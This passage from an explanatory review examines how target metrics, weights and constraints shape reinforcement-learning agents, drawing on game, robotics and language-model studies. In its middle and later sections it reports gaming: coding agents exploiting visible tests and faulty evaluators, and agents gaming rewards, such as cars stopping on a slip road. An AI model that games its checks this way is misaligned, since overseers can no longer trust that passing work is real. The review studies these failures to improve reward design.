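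Weights don't specify how often an event should happen, so a designer who wants two shots per turn has to try different weights until the agent fires about two. CARI makes this search easier because trying new weights doesn't require retraining. But there is no formula for turning a real player's statistics into weights, so the same researchers moved on to targets in CARMI.

### Six targets in a two-against-two game

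UBCL also uses targets, but needs no player data. Cilan and Özgövde first posted the UBCL paper in December 2025, and *IEEE Transactions on Games* later accepted it. They built a game in which two teams of two compete on a grid until time runs out. Players score by collecting coins and diamonds and by killing opponents. Coins are common and worth little. Diamonds are worth more, but they appear near roaming characters that kill any player they touch. A player can move in four directions, attack or wait, and an attack can also destroy a coin or diamond before the other team reaches it.

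Six metrics describe how someone plays:

| Metric | Calculation | Range of targets in training |
|---|---|---|
| Coin share | Score from coins ÷ total score | 0 to 1 |
| Diamond share | Score from diamonds ÷ total score | 0 to whatever the coin share leaves |
| Kill share | Score from kills ÷ total score | The remainder |
| Dominance | Total score ÷ a theoretical maximum | 0 to 1 |
| Teammate distance | Average distance ÷ the largest possible on the map | 0.15 to 1 |
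| Mobility | Cells visited ÷ cells that a player can visit | 0.15 to 1 |

Let b_t be the list of a player's six numbers after step t, and b* the target. The reward at each step is

r_t = λ · (‖b_{t−1} − b*‖ − ‖b_t − b*‖) / ‖b*‖,

where ‖·‖ is straight-line length and λ is a scaling constant. Apart from the division by ‖b*‖, this is the telescoping step reward that CARMI uses.

The division makes the same progress earn more when the target vector is shorter. With the ranges in the table, the vector's length can vary from about 0.62 to 2, so a step towards the shortest target can earn more than three times as much as an equal step towards the longest. This doesn't change which behaviour is best for a given target, but it probably gives short targets more influence on training.

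The order of the draws also skews the targets towards coins. The coin share is drawn first and the other two divide what is left, so the average target has a share of 0.5 for coins and 0.25 each for diamonds and kills. The targets are therefore not spread uniformly over the possible mixtures of the three, although the framework's name stands for Uniform Behavior Conditioned Learning.

All four players run the same network, each with its own target. Cilan and Özgövde trained it for nearly 200 million time steps, or about 5,500 hours of play, on one consumer-grade computer. They then tested it for 50 games in each of several fixed styles, including an aggressive player, a diamond collector, a coin collector and an explorer. Its averages came close to most of the targets.

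### Behaviour at the edges and in the interior

To compare targets with weights, Cilan and Özgövde trained their own version of CARI for the new game and an agent that only maximised its score. They then ran 1,000 games. In each, one player was either CARI or the score-maximising agent, and the other three were UBCL agents with random targets. They plotted every player's six final numbers on a two-dimensional chart using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which points differ most.

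The score-maximising agent learned a single style, close to the diamond collector's. CARI's points lay mostly around the edges of the chart, while UBCL's covered the edges and the interior.

The ten-turn mining game helps explain why weights can lead an agent to extreme behavior. Suppose the agent earns w₁ for each load of 10 ore and w₂ for each attack. Mining then earns w₁ per turn, raiding earns w₁ + w₂ and idling earns nothing. The best option is the same on every turn, so the agent does best by repeating it for the whole game. No choice of weights makes "50 ore and two attacks" the single best result, but a designer can set those numbers as a target.

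Weights can produce intermediate behaviour when returns diminish. In the budget example, an agent that maximised √x₁ + √x₂ divided its budget evenly, and a slightly higher weight on one activity would have shifted only part of the budget towards that activity. Most games probably have some diminishing returns, since more shots at an enemy that is already dead are worth nothing.

The 2021 paper's results are compatible with the finding about edges. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues ran CARI for 20,000 games with random weights. Its behaviour changed gradually as each weight rose, and they concluded that it offered a continuum of play-styles. However, each of their graphs plots behaviour against one weight while the other six vary at random, and an average over many extreme games can also change gradually. For example, if w₂ varies evenly between −2 and 2 in the mining game, every game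 ends with either 0 or 100 ore, but the average rises smoothly with w₁. When w₁ is −1, the agent raids throughout in a quarter of games and idles in the rest, so it averages 25 ore. When w₁ is −0.5, it averages 37.5.

The chart from the UBCL paper has weaknesses too. It has about 3,000 points for UBCL but only about 500 each for CARI and the score-maximising agent, and more points would fill more of the chart even if the agents were equally varied. It also reduces six dimensions to two, and the researchers judged coverage by eye instead of measuring it. The theory and the chart agree, though, so the finding is plausible for games in which the reward mostly adds up event by event.

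Covering the interior is useful for testing a game, because most real players are probably not extreme. But an agent in the middle of the chart can still behave strangely in ways the six metrics don't measure. Cilan and Özgövde give smoothness of motion as an example, and suggest that describing a player accurately might take hundreds of metrics.

### Targets that no player can meet

Many of UBCL's random targets are infeasible. A target of 1 for both teammate distance and mobility would require two players to stay as far apart as the map allows while each visits every cell. Four players can't all reach the maximum score because they compete for the same coins and diamonds. A player with a target of zero dominance must score nothing, and the three shares are then undefined.

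Cilan and Özgövde made the three shares add up to 1 and excluded very low targets for distance and mobility, but they deliberately kept the other infeasible targets. The agent earns reward for any movement towards a target, even an impossible one, so it can still learn which actions raise or lower each metric.

The drawback is that an agent with an impossible target has to compromise, and the designer doesn't control how. Over 1,250 games, the largest errors were in teammate distance, and agents moved around more than their mobility targets specified. The researchers show these errors only as box plots, without exact numbers. They suspect some of the low mobility targets were infeasible. An agent that has to collect coins all over the map can't also stay in one corner, so it misses the mobility target to meet the others.

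Cilan and Özgövde attribute the errors in teammate distance to the difficulty of coordinating with a partner who has other aims. But part of the error is unavoidable, because two teammates share the same distance and each receives a separate random target for it. If one has a target of 0.3 and the other 0.7, their errors must add up to at least 0.4. For two targets drawn independently between 0.15 and 1, the average gap is 0.28, so even perfect players would miss by an average of at least 0.14 each. Giving teammates a shared target would remove this part of the error and show how much is due to poor coordination.

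Agents that missed their target for kill share also tended to miss their target for dominance in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.47. A designer who sees such a miss can't tell from the numbers alone whether the target was impossible, the opponents were too strong or the agent was badly trained. For play-testing, only the strength of the opponents would be useful information about the game's difficulty.

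### Limits with automatically adjusted weights

Roy and colleagues first measured how hard it is to enforce several rules with fixed weights. Their game character has to reach a goal in a small arena while staying out of lava. It should also look at a marker at least 90% of the time and keep its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. A penalty is subtracted from the reward for each step on which the character looks away from the marker or its energy is too low. The researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination.

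| Habits required | Combinations tried | Agents that kept the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker | 7 | Many |
| Also avoid lava | 49 | 2 |
| Also keep energy up | 343 | 0 |

The agent ignored a rule when the penalty for breaking it was too small and neglected the goal when the penalty was too large. A finer search might have found weights that worked for all three rules. But each added rule multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and a designer without a large computing budget couldn't try many of them.

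Their alternative is to let the designer state how often each event may happen and have the training procedure find the weights. Each rule k has a cost C_k of 1 for every step that breaks it and a threshold d_k, as in the earlier example of forbidden terrain. At any moment the agent maximises

R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − … − λ_K C_K,

where R is the reward for the main task and each multiplier λ_k is a penalty weight. After each batch of experience, the procedure compares the agent's recent rate of breaking the rule, J_k, with the limit:

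λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + α(J_k − d_k)),

where α is a small step size. If the character spends 4% of its time in lava and the limit is 1%, the penalty grows by 0.03α. If the character is in lava only 0.5% of the time, the penalty shrinks by 0.005α, and the agent can concentrate on the goal again. The agent still maximises a weighted sum, but the designer only has to choose percentages, which are much easier to understand than weights.

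An impossible limit can make this procedure fail. For the first 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, then replaced the rule with one it could follow. The penalty kept growing while the rule was impossible, and the agent's performance collapsed. Rescaling all the weights, including the one on the main task, to add up to 1 prevented the collapse. UBCL doesn't have this problem because no weight grows when an agent keeps missing its target.

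The main experiment added two more rules, one against going too fast and one against spending more than 40% of the time in the air. Agents could follow any one of the five rules and still reach the goal. With all five at once, the agent learned to follow the rules but failed at the task entirely, which checking only the five limits would not have revealed. It had found a trivial way to stay within every limit, and any attempt to reach the goal risked breaking one.

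Roy and colleagues solved the problem by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to meet all six. It learned much faster when they also used the multiplier for this requirement as the weight on the main reward, which gives the agent credit for each bit of progress towards the goal. The same approach worked in a larger world with buildings, mountains and jump-pads, where after 50 million steps an agent had learned to follow four rules and reach its goal.

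The final arena result also shows that an agent could follow all three rules from the search over weights and still do the task. The 343 failures therefore came from the choice of weights or the difficulty of learning.

The experiment supports the 2022 proposal in one respect, because adding a metric turned a useless agent into a useful one. That metric was success at the main task, which the designers knew they wanted and had already included in the reward. The first five requirements had made the agent worse, since an agent with no rules learned to navigate quickly. Adding rules can therefore make good behaviours harder to learn, even when the rules permit them.

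Roy and colleagues measured only how well the agents followed the rules and performed the main task, so their results leave open whether the agents became more sensible in other ways. Limits also permit a wide range of behavior. For example, a rule that lets a character spend up to 40% of its time in the air also permits it never to jump, which might look odd if human players jump constantly.

### Stronger agents and faulty metrics

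The agent's capability also matters, because an unintended strategy is a problem only if the agent finds it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic study of this effect. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward, varying the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored them on a second reward that represented what the designer wanted.

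In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored worse on the true reward, and in four of these the decline was sudden. In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to join a busy road. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, which kept the many cars on the main road moving fast and left the waiting cars stuck.

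The COVID task is closer to the problem of missing metrics. The designer cared about public health, the economy and political cost, but the faulty reward left out political cost. A larger network brought in restrictions earlier than a smaller one and did well on both metrics in the reward, keeping intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness, which Pan and colleagues counted as politically costly.

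In the other four cases, greater capability did no harm. One reward for Riverraid favored staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, so that it survived without flying.

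In most of the tasks, the faulty reward and the true reward were positively correlated, even where larger agents did harm. A designer therefore can't rely on a metric just because it usually rises with the desired outcome.

Later findings are mixed, and most of them come from language models that write code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then checked the finished programs with hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but models with more general knowledge passed more of the hidden ones. On this measure, stronger models exploited the visible tests less, though even the best did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

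*EvilGenie* (2025) also reports that more capable models generally cheated less on its programming problems, with exceptions among OpenAI's models when the problems were ambiguous. It warns that the cheating may only have moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives this concern some support, since most of the five models it covers cheated more as tasks got harder. Stronger models find the same tasks easier, so comparing models on one set of tasks can make the more capable ones look less prone to cheating than they are.

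Other results agree with Pan and colleagues. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated 8% of the time, and cheating became common only in models that could predict what the faulty evaluator would accept. The type of training matters as well as size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models, and the one with more reinforcement learning exploited the benchmark's tasks 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the other. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about scale from such rates, because they cover different kinds of exploit under different conditions.

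These findings may differ because only some exploits score higher than the intended behaviour. The exploit in the traffic task did, so an agent good enough to find it had a reason to use it. In *SpecBench*, a correct program also passes the visible tests, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. Target metrics are more like *SpecBench*. Mining 5,000 minerals in the normal way meets the target as well as any trick does, so a stronger agent has no extra reason to choose the trick, but no reason to avoid it either. This is an inference, because none of the nine rewards in the 2022 study was a target of this kind.

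### Direct tests of the number of metrics

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained agents on different numbers of target metrics in the same environment and compared their behaviour on held-out metrics. Such an experiment would address the question that Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues left open in 2022, and several existing experiments come close to doing so.

Of the experiments in games, Cilan and Özgövde's comes closest to testing what adding metrics does. They trained separate agents with four, five and six metrics under the same conditions. The first agent had the three shares and dominance, the second added teammate distance, and the third added mobility. All three agents' rewards rose at similar rates, so adding the fifth and sixth metrics didn't noticeably slow learning. But they compared only the learning curves, which reflect how well each agent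 met its own targets. They don't report how the four-metric agent moved around the map or how far it stayed from its teammate, so their results don't show whether adding metrics brought unmeasured behaviour closer to what the designers wanted.

The three shares always add up to 1, so any two determine the third. The agents therefore had at most three, four and five independent metrics, fewer than their labels suggest.

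Adding the redundant share changes how far some near misses are from the target, though it doesn't rule out any behaviour that meets the other targets exactly. Suppose an agent's coin and diamond shares are both 0.1 too high. With only those two metrics, the agent is 0.14 from its target. Its kill share must be 0.2 too low, so including that metric raises the distance to 0.24. If its coin share is instead 0.1 too high and its diamond share 0.1 too low, the kill share is exactly right and the distance stays at 0.14. The redundant metric therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid the first kind of miss. Adding a redundant metric would be a useful control in an experiment. If it changed behaviour as much as adding an informative metric did, the cause would be the shape of the reward, not a tighter description of the play-style.

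The clearest experiment with held-out measurements is in *SpecBench*, where Zhao and colleagues widened the visible tests in two stages and kept the hidden tests the same. The original visible tests checked one feature at a time. The first stage added tests that combined features, and the second added combinations about as difficult as those in the hidden tests. For a database program, adding combined tests cut the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates from 35 percentage points to 9. For a C compiler, a wider set of tests increased the gap by 25 points, and on several other tasks the gap hardly changed.

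Zhao and colleagues conclude that more tests help when an agent can do the task but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it. In the compiler task, the extra tests placed conflicting requirements on closely connected parts of the program. This resembles the arena character, which could follow each of the five rules separately but could not follow them all while also reaching the goal.

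The comparison is limited evidence about target metrics. The agents received test results as they worked, but the researchers didn't train them on those results. The added tests were also of a new kind, so the experiment changed both the number of tests and their relevance. The gap is a difference between two pass rates, so it can shrink when the visible tests get harder, even if the program hasn't improved.

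Two studies of rubrics vary the number of criteria more directly. A rubric is a checklist that one AI model uses to grade another's output. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares rubrics generated with 1, 5, 10 and 20 criteria per item. The grader's agreement with human preferences about images rose from 69.8% to 74.4%. That test measured how well the grader judged existing images, before any model had trained against it and could exploit it.

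In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a random part of the checklist removed at each step. They measured answer quality with a stronger grader on a separate set of questions. On science questions, their largest model scored 50.4 late in training with the full checklist and 57.4 with about half the criteria removed at each step. On medical questions, the scores were 28.2 and 30.1. Using fewer criteria at a time gave better results, but the selection changed at every step, so the model was still trained on all the criteria over time. The benefit may have come from making the reward harder to predict, which would fit Manheim's advice to change metrics before people learn to game them.

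How a reward combines its metrics can also affect the outcome, even when the metrics stay the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an AI agent trained on a weighted sum of five scores, one for correct answers and four for good working habits. After about 1,300 steps, the habit scores were still rising, but accuracy had begun to fall. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a medical model was trained on a weighted sum of checklist items, and its score on doctors' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers grouped the same items and gave credit only if every item in a group was met, they recovered about a third of the loss.

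## Case reports from StarCraft II and a six-legged robot

The 2022 warning was that an agent in a strategy game might gather the right amount of resources in an unexpected way. In 2017, researchers had trained agents on a resource-based score in StarCraft II, and most of the agents mined steadily and did nothing else.

### Agents that only mined

When Vinyals and colleagues released StarCraft II as a research environment in 2017, they tried two rewards on the full game: the final result and the change in the Blizzard score, which players normally see on the victory screen. The score adds up a player's current resources, researched upgrades, and units and buildings, including those still under construction. Mining raises it, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged because the minerals turn into something of equal value.

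The agents played on a tournament map against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents. Both sides played Terran, one of the game's three factions, and a game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. The researchers tested three neural network designs and ran 100 experiments per method with randomly chosen learning settings, each lasting 600 million training steps.

No agent learned to win a single game. Most of those trained on the Blizzard score kept their starting workers mining and built no more units or structures. The most successful agent rewarded only for the result used the Terran ability to lift buildings and move them out of the enemy's reach. A player loses only when all their buildings are gone, so the weak opponent often ran out of time to destroy them. The agent then got 0 for a tie instead of −1 for a loss.

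### Unintended strategy or failure to learn

Lifting the buildings comes close to being an unintended strategy, because it improved the agent's result in a way that depended on the researchers' time limit. But a win was worth more than a tie, so an agent able to beat the easiest opponent would have had no reason to lift its buildings.

The idle economy is mainly a failure to learn. Suppose a worker costs 50 minerals and then mines 50 a minute. Building one leaves the score unchanged at first but raises it by 50 points after a minute of mining and by 1,000 after twenty. An agent that was good at maximising the Blizzard score would therefore build workers, expand to new mines and protect them with an army.

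The agents probably missed this because the benefit comes late. Training a worker and sending it to mine takes several correct commands. The learning method used stretches of 40 decisions, or about 13 seconds of play, and relied on the agent's own estimates for everything after that. But a careless command to a worker that is already mining reduces income immediately. Leaving the workers alone is therefore easy to learn early, and most agents never progressed beyond it.

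The resource-collection practice game supports this explanation, because the designers wanted only the resources that the agent was rewarded for collecting. The table gives average totals.

| Player | Resources collected |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 |
| Best of many untrained networks | 2,318 |
| Trained convolutional network with memory | 3,351 |
| Trained network of a type used for Atari games | 3,356 |
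| Trained convolutional network without memory | 3,978 |
| Novice human | 6,880 |
| Grandmaster | 7,566 |

Only the best agent learned to build more workers, and it still collected 53% of the grandmaster's total. The intended strategy would have nearly doubled its reward, so the metric did not cause the shortfall.

An agent that never built a worker failed at maximising, but if the designers had instead set a target of 3,350 units, it could have met the target almost exactly, and training would not have pushed it to improve. No agent was trained on such a target in these experiments, but they show that the idle economy is easy to learn, so it is a plausible outcome whenever the target is low enough.

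Some problems with the Blizzard score would have remained even if the agent had learned better. Destroying the enemy doesn't raise the score, and winning ends the game, which stops the income. A strong agent might have built a large economy, defended it and let the game run to the time limit. Some of the fixed-weight agents compared with CARI apparently did something similar to keep collecting their spacing reward.

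### AlphaStar's description of a human game

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a later StarCraft II agent that used a far more detailed list of whole-episode statistics. The researchers extracted a statistic z from a recording of a human game. It has two parts, a build order and a set of cumulative statistics. The build order lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in sequence. The cumulative statistics record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. With only ten options at each step, there would be 10²⁰ possible build orders.

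AlphaStar first learned by imitation, predicting human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. The researchers gave the network z as an input but set it to zero in a random 10% of cases, so the network learned how people play both when they follow a particular plan and in general.

Reinforcement learning came next. The main reward was again the result of the game, with no discount for delay. In some games, the agent also received a z from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it. Two distances measured how well it did so:

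- **Edit distance**, for the build order, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. If the human built worker, worker, depot, barracks and the agent built worker, depot, worker, barracks, the distance is 2.
- **Hamming distance**, for the cumulative statistics, is the number of entries that differ between two lists. If each entry records only whether something was present, a game with one tank and a game with thirty tanks count as the same.

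Each extra reward was active with a probability of 25%. If the two draws were independent, neither was active 56% of the time.

The researchers wanted z to help the agent explore. An agent that has learned to win with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft because it uses them badly, so trial and error alone would probably lead it back to ground units. Rewarding it for following a human plan that includes aircraft keeps it building them long enough to learn how to use them.

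Even this detailed description covers only what a player builds, not where the army goes, when it attacks or how it fights. An agent could copy the opening and the list of units and then stand still. AlphaStar's training discouraged this by also rewarding wins and using opponents that punished passivity, whereas CARMI received no reward for winning.

A separate penalty also encouraged AlphaStar to play like humans. It applied throughout reinforcement learning and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the agent's action probabilities differed from those of the policy trained by imitation. Dima and colleagues later proposed the same measure for keeping an agent close to a default policy. The penalty covers the many small decisions that z leaves open, such as how to move an army, but it depends on complete recordings of human games.

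This pull may have discouraged some unintended behaviour. AlphaStar could aim at places outside its camera view more accurately than people can, and select groups of units more flexibly. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these advantages, which they credit to the human data. Their evidence is a statement by the professional player Dario Wünsch, who found its play fair and not superhuman. Wünsch was a member of the team, so his statement is an informed impression rather than an independent measurement.

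### What the AlphaStar comparisons isolate

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Those games used the version of the policy that receives no z and chooses its own strategy, so the ranking doesn't measure how closely AlphaStar could follow a requested strategy. In an experiment closer to what a game tester needs, the researchers trained 17 opponents with z fixed to hand-picked strategies, such as building flying units early, and used them to check whether the main agents could cope with unfamiliar plans.

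They also tested how much each use of human data contributed, using only one map and one match-up. The table shows Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses. A bot that never acts is fixed at 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" and "elite" opponents are rated 418 and 603.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
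| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the pull towards human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the statistic z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's very easy opponent, which fits the failures of 2017. Pulling the agent towards human play raised its rating by 380 points, and adding the statistics raised it by another 140. Under the paper's rating formula, a player with a 140-point lead wins about 64% of games.

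The last row shows only the combined effect of z's parts. It adds the input and both extra rewards together, so either the build order or the cumulative statistics could account for all of the gain. The researchers also added z after the pull towards human play and never tested it alone. The effects of the two may overlap, in which case z would have added more without the pull. Alternatively, z may work well only when the pull fills in the details that z leaves out.

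Part of the benefit could also have come from more varied opponents. These agents trained against current and past versions of themselves, so if they followed many human plans, they would also have faced many. The agents used for the ratings included the 17 with hand-picked strategies, which would favour an agent with experience against varied opponents.

More importantly, Elo measures strength, which AlphaStar was trained to increase. A test of the 2022 proposal would have to measure something outside the reward, such as how often the army stands idle, with and without z. Comparing AlphaStar with the idle miners of 2017 can't replace such a test, because AlphaStar also had a different network, human recordings, a league of opponents and 44 days of training on specialised hardware.

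### A robot that walked on its elbows

In one robotics case, a search met every target metric exactly, in a way its designers had thought impossible. For *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage, such as a missing leg, in under two minutes. They prepared thousands of different gaits in simulation so that a damaged robot could try a few and keep one that still worked.

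To make sure the gaits differed, they described each by six numbers, the share of time each foot touched the ground. They rounded each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Each combination works like a target vector with six metrics. For each one, they searched for the gait that carried the robot farthest forward in five seconds.

A controller for this robot has 36 settings with 21 possible values each, which gives about 4 × 10⁴⁷ controllers. On average, more than 10⁴³ of them share each combination of foot contacts, though most presumably make the robot walk badly or not at all.

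The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, starts with 400 random controllers and then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a stored controller at random, copies it and changes some of its settings.
2. It simulates the new controller and records the foot contacts and the distance covered.
3. It stores the new controller if no other gait has that combination of contacts, or if the new one goes farther than the gait already stored there.

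After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the collection held about 13,000 gaits. The algorithm is evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, because it alters whole controllers and keeps the best, and no agent learns from rewards as it acts.

One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground throughout. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team expected this combination to remain empty, but the algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The contact measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over.

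The six metrics covered every foot, but they all concerned foot contact, and adding more metrics of that kind would not have helped. For example, a target for the number of footsteps would be redundant, because that number must be zero whenever foot contact is zero.

A target of 100% for the share of time that the top of the robot's body faces upwards would exclude this gait. The metric has to be defined carefully, because some measures of orientation could miss the problem. Cully and colleagues also tried a set of body-orientation metrics, which record how often the body is turned by more than 0.9 degrees in each direction. A robot that leans two degrees to the left throughout gets the same roll values as one that has rolled 170 degrees to the left and lies almost on its back, so these metrics could fail to distinguish walking upright from walking upside down.

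With the better metric, zero foot contact might be infeasible, although the team had wrongly believed that before. The robot might instead find a way to drag itself along on its belly. Each extra metric with five levels also multiplies the number of combinations by five, so a seventh metric would raise it to 78,125 and make the collection harder to fill.

Whether to exclude the elbow gait depends on the purpose. Lehman and colleagues list it among unexpected but valid solutions, and it could help a robot with six broken feet. On the physical robot, however, the camera that measures speed sits on top of the body. Walking upside down could block or damage the camera, and none of the six metrics included it.

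Reinforcement learning can produce similar behaviour. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) compares MAP-Elites with a common reinforcement-learning method on a simulated six-legged robot. When the robot moved without sensor feedback, the reinforcement learner quite often flipped it over and made it walk upside down. The paper attributes this partly to the robot's shape, since its lower legs extend above the knee joints. The learner's median distance was 1.5 metres, compared with 3 metres for MAP-Elites, so walking upside down may have been a poor solution that it got stuck in. As with the idle miners, better learning might have removed the odd behaviour without changing the metric.

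### Newer reports from long games

Most recent reports from long strategy games concern language models that play by issuing commands. The most relevant, *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026), measures how often a running score is misleading. It compares pairs of positions from recorded games and calls a pair a scoreboard trap if the position with the higher current score led to the worse outcome. Across eight strategy games, between 8% and 68% of pairs were traps.

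In Freeciv, a game about building an empire over hundreds of turns, the figure was 26%. It fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. This makes sense because players have to invest early, and a player who is building for later can look weak at first.

Liu and colleagues then trained a language model to play Freeciv with three different rewards. One used only the final score and another used the running score. The third used a judge, a separate model trained on replayed games to predict which of two positions would end better. Training began with the last 20 turns of the game and moved to earlier starting points in stages. The table shows how much the average final score rose during each stage.

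| Reward | Last 20 turns | Last 40 turns | Last 80 turns | All 120 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| Running score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |

The running score did worst with 80 turns left, when traps were still common, but the damage had largely disappeared by the end of training. The agent trained on the running score finished with an average of 23.3 points, compared with 23.2 for the final-score agent and 21.3 for the agent trained on the judge alone. The best mixture, which shifted from the final score to the judge as each game went on, reached 23.4. Frequent traps therefore need not lower an agent's eventual score much, at least for this model and this length of game.

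The experiment suggests a risk in adding targets for the middle of an episode, such as 30 ore by turn 5 in the mining game. Such a target can rule out an agent that gathers everything early and then stops, but if the designer sets it too high, it can also rule out an agent that invests first and gathers later. Taking mid-game targets from human records would reduce this risk, because those numbers already reflect how much people invest. The experiment does not show agents exploiting a missing metric, because the running score and the goal are the same quantity at different times.

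In one set of tasks in *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), which uses a factory-building game, an agent must build a production line that makes a given item faster than a target rate. The evaluation measures output over 60 seconds of game time. A factory that stops immediately fails, but a line that runs out of fuel after two minutes would still pass. A longer check would catch more of these lines, as would an added metric for the fuel supply.

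Other reports describe poor play more than clever exploitation. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents through 23 games of Civilization VI, a sample they call a pilot. The agents were instructed to check every 20 turns how close each player was to victory, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they didn't check at all in the last 20 turns. They also carried out only about half to two-thirds of the short-term plans they had stated.

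*SAGA* (2026) covers a similar game in which the only feedback is a final score. It reports that competing agents sacrificed city development before other investments. City development counts towards success in such games, so neglecting it looks like short-sightedness rather than exploiting the score. None of these newer reports covers an agent trained to finish with a chosen set of totals.

### What selected anecdotes can establish

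One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. The elbow gait proves that six foot-contact metrics do not force a robot to walk on its feet. A case can also show how an unintended behaviour satisfies the metrics, which helps a designer think of a better metric.

Case reports can't show how common the problem is. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers who work with simulated evolution, received 90 submissions, and selected from these for a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes. People rarely submit stories about experiments that went as expected, so nobody knows how many of those there were for each surprising one. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that surprise is subjective and that hindsight can make a result look more predictable than it was.

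Anecdotes also can't settle whether adding or changing metrics usually helps, because the same collection has examples where it did and where it didn't. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by the height reached by the block that started lowest. This ruled out the towers, but some creatures became long poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

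Peter Bentley evolved tables using several separate metrics, including whether the top was flat, whether the table stayed upright under a load and whether it was light enough to carry. This produced several working designs, and one table was built and still in use almost two decades later. Bentley's metrics covered different requirements, while Krcah replaced one measure of height with another, which fits the 2022 advice to use varied metrics. However, two hand-picked examples are not enough to confirm that advice.

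The StarCraft II baselines are somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers ran many experiments and reported what most of the score-trained agents did. The report of lifted buildings is closer to an anecdote, since it covers only the most successful agent.

A researcher could also use the robot experiment to measure how common upside-down gaits are, by counting them in each collection of about 13,000 gaits. Repeating the search with two, four and six foot-contact metrics, and then with metrics of other kinds, would show whether the upside-down share falls as more metrics are added or only as the metrics become more varied. Body orientation would be the held-out metric in every version that did not include it.

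## Language models: single outcome scores and added reward signals

AI companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An episode is one complete answer or task, and the trajectory is everything the model generates during the episode.

### Training on a score and following an instruction

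A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program or a second model gives each finished answer a score, r.
3. The procedure converts each score into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of that group of answers.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

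If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. A model is therefore reinforced as strongly for reaching the right result through a trick as for reaching it by reasoning. Similarly, CARMI's total reward depended only on how the game ended.

A user can also tell a trained model to reach a target figure. The model's weights do not change during the task, so it responds to the instruction according to what it learned in earlier training. Bad behaviour is then evidence about how the model interprets such instructions. Training a model on the same figure could produce better or worse behaviour.

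### A simulated year of business

The company Andon Labs runs a test of the second kind, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model operates a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays daily fees. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and reduced the scoring to this one figure.

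The instructions include "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", measured at the end of the simulated year. The target has no upper limit, so the model has never earned enough. "Whatever it takes" could also suggest that ordinary business ethics don't apply.

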